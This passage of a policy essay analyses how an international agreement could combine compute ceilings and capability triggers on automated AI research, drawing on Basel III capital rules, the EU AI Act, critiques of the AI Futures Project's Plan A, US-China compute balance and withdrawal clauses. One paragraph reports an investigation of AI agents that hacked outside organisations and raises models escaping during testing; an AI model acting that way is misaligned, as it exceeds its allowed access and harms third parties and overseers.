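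Neither limit's legal status changes during this time. But a government that signed mainly for the ceiling would be relying on the tests within a year, perhaps before they were reliable.

### Applying the stricter limit

The simplest rule is that the stricter limit governs, so a developer may do only what both limits allow. Under this rule, B's developer must wait, and C's developer may not train its model. No official may waive either limit, which matters when states suspect each other of favouring their own companies.

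The word "stricter" is unclear when the limits impose different kinds of duty, because nobody can rank a 90-day wait against a cut in research share. An agreement should therefore impose the duties from both limits. The rule also needs the clause on refused tests and the narrow exemption for projects like C that were suggested earlier, and someone will have to decide which projects qualify for the exemption.

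### Evidence from bank capital rules

Bank regulators already combine a simple limit with a measured one. Capital is the part of a bank's funding that comes from its owners, and it absorbs losses before depositors lose anything. Under a risk-weighted requirement, a bank needs more capital for riskier assets. For example, a government bond may be counted at zero, while an ordinary business loan is counted at its full value. The international Basel III rules require banks to have Tier 1 capital, the best-quality kind, equal to at least 6% of their risk-weighted assets.

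The leverage ratio ignores risk and requires Tier 1 capital of at least 3% of a bank's total exposures, which are roughly its assets. Regulators added it as a backstop after the financial crisis, because many banks had borrowed far too much while their risk-weighted figures looked healthy. A bank must meet both requirements, so it holds whichever amount is higher. For a bank with €1,000 billion of assets and an average risk weight of 40%:

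risk-weighted requirement = 0.06 × 0.40 × 1,000 = €24 billion

leverage requirement = 0.03 × 1,000 = €30 billion

The leverage ratio binds, so the bank could raise its average risk weight to 50% by swapping safe assets for riskier ones without needing more capital. Critics of the leverage ratio feared that banks would make this kind of swap.

Acosta Smith, Grill and Lang (2017), in *The leverage ratio, risk-taking and bank stability*, used data on EU banks from 2005 to 2014 to test whether a leverage ratio requirement leads banks to take more risk. They treated the announcement of the requirement at the end of 2009 as a natural experiment, comparing banks below the proposed 3% minimum, which had a reason to change their behaviour, with banks above it. Their measure of risk was risk-weighted assets as a share of total assets. Among banks below the minimum, this share rose by about 1.5 to 2.5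 percentage points more than it would have otherwise.

They then estimated how capital and risk-taking each affect a bank's probability of distress. For banks with little capital, the benefit of a higher leverage ratio was about ten times the harm from extra risk. In a simulation that combined the two results, a minimum leverage ratio of 3%, 4% or 5% reduced the probability of distress, even when the increase in risk-taking was three times the estimate.

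The increase in risk-taking is the better-supported finding, though banks that were short of capital just after a crisis may have differed from the others in ways the comparison missed. The fall in distress comes from a simulation rather than from observed bank failures. Still, the study offers a reasonable answer to the critics. A binding backstop does push firms towards whatever it doesn't measure, but the push can be small when a risk-sensitive rule also applies.

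The Basel rules also limit how far banks can benefit from their own measurements. Large banks may calculate risk weights with their own models, which gives them a reason to build models that understate risk. Under reforms agreed in 2017, a bank's total risk-weighted assets may not fall below 72.5% of what the standard formula gives. If the bank's models give €300 billion and the formula gives €500 billion, the bank must use €362.5 billion. An AI agreement could copy this. If good test results can raise a developer's cap on research compute from 10% to 40%, the agreement could hold the cap at 15% until outside testers confirm the developer's own results.

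US regulators have loosened a backstop that they considered too tight. The largest American banks had to meet an enhanced supplementary leverage ratio of 5%, a 3% minimum plus a fixed 2% buffer. In November 2025, the Federal Reserve and two other agencies replaced the fixed buffer with half of each bank's surcharge for systemic importance, so a bank with a 2% surcharge needs 4%. The agencies argued that the ratio had too often been the binding limit, which discouraged banks from holding and trading US Treasury bonds, among the safest assets. Michael Barr, a Federal Reserve governor, opposed the change because it would reduce the capital of the largest banks' subsidiaries.

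A compute ceiling can be too tight and later too loose without anyone changing it, as the table of binding limits shows. To keep the ceiling six months behind the trigger, negotiators would set it at about 2.4 (6^0.5) times the compute needed to meet the trigger. That gives 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP at signing, 2.0 × 10^25 after a year and 3.4 × 10^24 after two. A lower ceiling may be wise, but it would be the main limit rather than a backstop.

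The comparison with banks fails in several ways. Both bank rules set a capital requirement, so a regulator can apply the larger one. Capital also reduces the damage when a risky bet goes wrong, which is why the extra risk-taking in the study did so little harm. A FLOP ceiling does not reduce the damage in this way, and if developers respond to it by finding methods that get more ability from each FLOP, they undo the protection it provides.

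A bank that keeps adding risk also becomes subject again to a requirement that rises with each addition. In the invented agreement, a developer faces the same wait and the same 10% cap whether its model doubles the pace of research or multiplies it by 20. The bank rules suggest that the developer's duties should grow with the measured pace. Bank regulators can also use decades of bank failures to set their ratios, but nobody has a comparable record for automated AI research.

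### Compute as a presumption: the EU AI Act

An agreement can instead treat the compute limit as a presumption that evidence can rebut. The EU AI Act does this, although its presumption triggers safety duties rather than a ban.

Under *Article 51* of the EU AI Act (European Commission page, text as of July 27, 2026), a general-purpose model has "systemic risk" if it has high-impact capabilities, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has them. Capability therefore governs when the two tests disagree, and the compute threshold determines who must produce evidence about the model's capabilities.

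The European Commission's *Article 52* page describes the procedure. A provider, the company that puts the model on the market, must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting the condition, or of learning that it will. When it does, it may argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below 10^25 FLOP, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel. The provider of a designated model must wait six months before asking for a reassessment, and must give new reasons.

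Much of the detail comes from the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), which are not binding but show how the Commission intends to enforce the Act. Providers should estimate a training run's compute before it starts, so the presumption can apply before there is a model to test. A provider that contests the presumption bears the burden of proof and should submit actual or forecast test scores. Its duties continue while the Commission considers the case. Safeguards do not rebut the presumption, because a model that needs them still poses the risk.

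Some legal scholars read the test slightly differently. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) argues that high-impact capabilities are necessary but not sufficient, and that a model must also pose a systemic risk as the Act defines it elsewhere. On that reading, a provider's model could be found to have high-impact capabilities and still escape classification.

When deciding whether to designate a model below the threshold, the Commission considers criteria in an annex to the Act. Mishcon de Reya's *Criteria for the designation of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk* lists the number of parameters (the model's internal numbers), the training data and the compute among the criteria. The European Commission's preliminary guidance on AI agents adds that a model's autonomy or use of tools can be decisive. This would help with a project like B, whose danger lies in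 its model's ability to do research.

*The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues for using the power on ESM3, a biological model that designs proteins. ESM3 took 10^24 FLOP to train, a tenth of the threshold, but the paper considers it advanced enough to qualify. The guidelines, however, exclude many specialised models from the rules for general-purpose AI, such as those that can only play chess or forecast the weather, however much compute they took. A narrow model like C might therefore fall outside those rules with no need for a rebuttal, but only after an argument about how narrow it is.

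Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests on August 24, 2026, three weeks after gaining its enforcement powers. Providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) describes an investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that hacked outside organisations. It raises the question of whether the EU's AI Act covers a model that escapes during testing.

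The power to designate smaller models may develop more slowly. *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation* (Bertuzzi, 2026) cites an internal document showing that the Commission had given low priority in 2026 to rules on the criteria for designation. In a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the people who drafted the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice said they had expected only about 5 to 15 providers to fall under the systemic-risk duties, and doubted that 10^25 FLOP would remain a suitable threshold.

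The EU rule has weaknesses as a template for limiting automated research. It wrongly puts the burden of proof on the authority for B and D, because both are below 10^25 FLOP, while C's developer has to defend a model that barely affects research. B's developer could also use its model throughout a three-month inquiry, during which software efficiency would grow about 1.6-fold at a rate of 6× a year.

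The EU standard is also relative. The Commission says the level that counts as "most advanced" will rise as capabilities increase. That keeps the number of regulated companies manageable, but a model that could automate research last year can still do so after better models appear, so a treaty would need a fixed level of research ability.

Finally, the Act mainly concerns models on the market. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used only for research and development before release. The European Commission's *General FAQ* extends the rules to models used internally for processes essential to a product or service, but a company could argue that research on its next model isn't such a process. An agreement about automated research therefore has to cover internal use explicitly.

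### Deciding case by case

A body with authority over both limits could judge each project on its facts. It could allow C, restrict B and draw its own conclusion from D's refusal. But its members might decide according to their own interests, or the body might fail to decide, as the American and Chinese vetoes in the MIRI draft would allow.

*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of the AI Futures Project's Plan A, argues that the plan covers in detail how governments would see and destroy each other's compute, but contains little about how they would decide what the compute may be used for. In one episode of the plan's scenario, a Chinese company finds a way for models to keep learning on the job. American regulators want to ban the method, Chinese regulators don't, and the two presidents threaten and bargain until China agrees to a ban. More generally, the AI Futures Project expects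 countries to ban practices that most of them consider unsafe, with each country's view "weighted by bargaining clout".

The critic objects that states sign agreements largely to leave less to bargain over later. The World Trade Organization's dispute system, for example, is supposed to produce different results from a contest of strength. Without such a procedure, governments would be reluctant to expose their data centres to a rival. The critic also doubts that a tie-breaking rule was left out by accident, since any rule that suits the United States will probably be unacceptable to China.

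One of the plan's authors replied that the group had debated how much structure to impose and still thought it had made the right choice. The author said countries would have to handle disputes case by case, but with open research and the threat of compute destruction they would be better off than they are now. The author offered to adopt a better procedure if someone proposed one.

The critic answered that leaders would be trading a vague danger from AI for a definite one from their main rival. Radar can detect a missile launch, whereas the sign of an AI takeoff might be a disputed finding by a panel of experts. A government might also destroy the other side's chips for unrelated reasons, such as its own economy depending less on chips. The critic has the stronger case, because Plan A may well be better than the status quo but can't help if governments won't sign it.

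Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that monitoring can show that a state has broken an obligation, but that the parties still have to trust the rules for classifying activities, the standards of evidence and whoever settles disputes. He would start with narrow duties, limited inspections and third-party dispute resolution.

The three rules give these results for the invented projects:

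| Project | Stricter limit governs | Compute creates a presumption | A body decides case by case |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 90-day wait, share cut to 10% | No duties until the authority proves its case | Depends on whose measurement prevails |
| C | Forbidden | Forbidden unless the developer rebuts the presumption | Probably allowed, after a delay |
| D | Unsettled, unless refusal counts as failure | No duties until the authority finds other evidence | Depends on how members read the refusal |

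An agreement could use the first rule for most cases but presume that the ceiling applies to narrow models like C unless their developers prove otherwise before training past it. A model whose developer refused testing would be treated as meeting the trigger. A technical panel would decide only questions of fact, such as whether B's model doubles the pace of research, and the agreement would set the consequences in advance.

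The text also has to specify what happens if the panel splits evenly, as a panel of American and Chinese experts often might. One option is to impose the 90-day wait once and let it lapse unless new evidence appears. A rival could abuse this by challenging every new model. If each state could challenge another's developer only twice a year, each rival's unresolved challenges could delay that developer by at most 180 days a year.

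### States with unequal compute

The choice of limit also affects the balance of power between states. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, a report for Forethought, Parrack (2026) estimates that the United States has about nine times as much AI compute as China. He puts this lead at several years and considers it more valuable than the American research lead of a few months.

Suppose the United States has 9 units of compute and China has 1. The speeds in the next table assume that research pace varies with the square root of research compute, as in Cotra's model, and that each country pools its research.

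| Rule for research compute | United States | China | American speed relative to China's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each may use 15% of its compute | 1.35 units | 0.15 units | 3 times |
| Each may use 0.15 units | 0.15 units | 0.15 units | Equal |
| The United States may use 0.25 units and China 0.15 | 0.25 units | 0.15 units | 1.3 times |

The American lead in research compute remains under an equal share but disappears under an equal absolute ceiling. With the AI Futures Project's exponent of 0.7, the American advantage in the first row would be a factor of about 4.7.

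Companies don't pool their chips, so the advantage of any one of them is smaller. Parrack estimates that a leading American company has about 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart, which may make its research about 1.9 times as fast. Parrack also considers the objection that China might combine its companies' compute while American companies continued to compete.

An equal ceiling on research compute would still leave the United States with more compute overall. Parrack imagines China putting half of its one unit of compute into research. If an American programme used the same amount, the United States would have 8.5 of its 9 units left for customers, the armed forces and safety work, 17 times China's remaining 0.5. American negotiators might therefore accept equal research ceilings as long as the agreement didn't limit total compute, and Chinese negotiators would have good reason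 to ask for such a limit.

A capability trigger applies regardless of how many chips a state has, but it applies to the leader first. Suppose the American lead is seven months. An American company with a model over the trigger would wait 90 days while its Chinese rival continued at full speed. When the rival crossed the same trigger, it would wait too, and much of the lead would return. Under a capability freeze, the rival could keep advancing until its research models reached the frozen level, and the American lead in research models would disappear.

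Each side can describe its preferred rule as fair. Friedman argues that Beijing would see an agreement preserving a decisive American advantage as containment, while Washington would resist giving China the time and research access to catch up. The Washington Naval Treaty dealt with a similar problem by allowing the United States, Britain and Japan battleship fleets in the ratio 5:5:3. The third row of the table uses the same 5:3 ratio. Japan came to resent its lower limit and gave notice in 1934 that it would leave.

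The choice of which limit governs also affects the United States and China differently. If the stricter limit governs, American companies will often face the trigger first, and an absolute ceiling on research will take more compute from them than from Chinese companies. If exceeding the compute threshold creates only a presumption, more American runs will cross it, and a country with fewer chips will have an extra reason to develop efficient models that stay below it. Negotiators could offset these differences by combining an equal share cap, which favours the United States, with a trigger, which favours China.

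### Leaving the agreement

A state that loses a dispute can threaten to leave. Friedman reports that Plan A estimates a chance of about 48% that the agreement will collapse or become seriously impaired within ten years. If the risk were the same each year, it would be about 6% a year, or 28% over five years.

In a July 2026 workshop paper, *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke considers how an agreement that caps training compute should end. He reviewed eight treaties or pairs of treaties, on subjects including nuclear weapons, warships and the climate. He found none with specific criteria for ending the whole treaty because it had achieved its purpose. They mostly set out how a state may leave early.

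Finke recommends a five-year term. A new organisation would spend that time working out the conditions for relaxing the compute limit. These conditions would have to address rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the parties couldn't agree on them after five years, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. He prefers this to a fixed end date alone, because developers that expect the limit to lapse could prepare for a burst of activity.

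Like the designers of a layered agreement, Finke has to choose between accuracy and ease of checking. Anyone can verify that five years have passed, but that is weak evidence that AI has become safer. Progress in safety research is a better guide but harder to verify. He thinks capability limits might not need separate conditions for relaxing them, since they would target the danger directly. But nobody has yet defined capability levels that developers couldn't manipulate, so he starts with compute.

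He would let a state withdraw on four months' notice because of extraordinary events, mainly a state outside the agreement suddenly acquiring enough chips to catch up. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, so a signatory would have time to respond before the outsider could use its new facility. The notice period is short for a treaty, at the 28th percentile of 86 agreements in an earlier study.

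Other parties don't always accept a withdrawal made under such a clause. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty under one in 2002. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003, but many other members still don't accept it as valid.

The four-month notice period is long enough for software efficiency to grow about 1.8-fold, at a rate of 6× a year. It also limits how long a triggered duty can bind a state that withdraws. If a developer must wait nine months before using a model for capabilities research, its state could give notice on the first day and free it from the last five months. A layered agreement should therefore provide that any wait or freeze that began before withdrawal runs its full course. Other states couldn't force a departing power to comply, but they would have clear grounds for treating early use of the model as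 a violation.

The two limits don't have to end together. Finke expects the parties to raise the compute ceiling in steps, and the trigger could remain in force throughout. Each step would allow larger runs, and tests of the resulting models would show whether the next step was safe.
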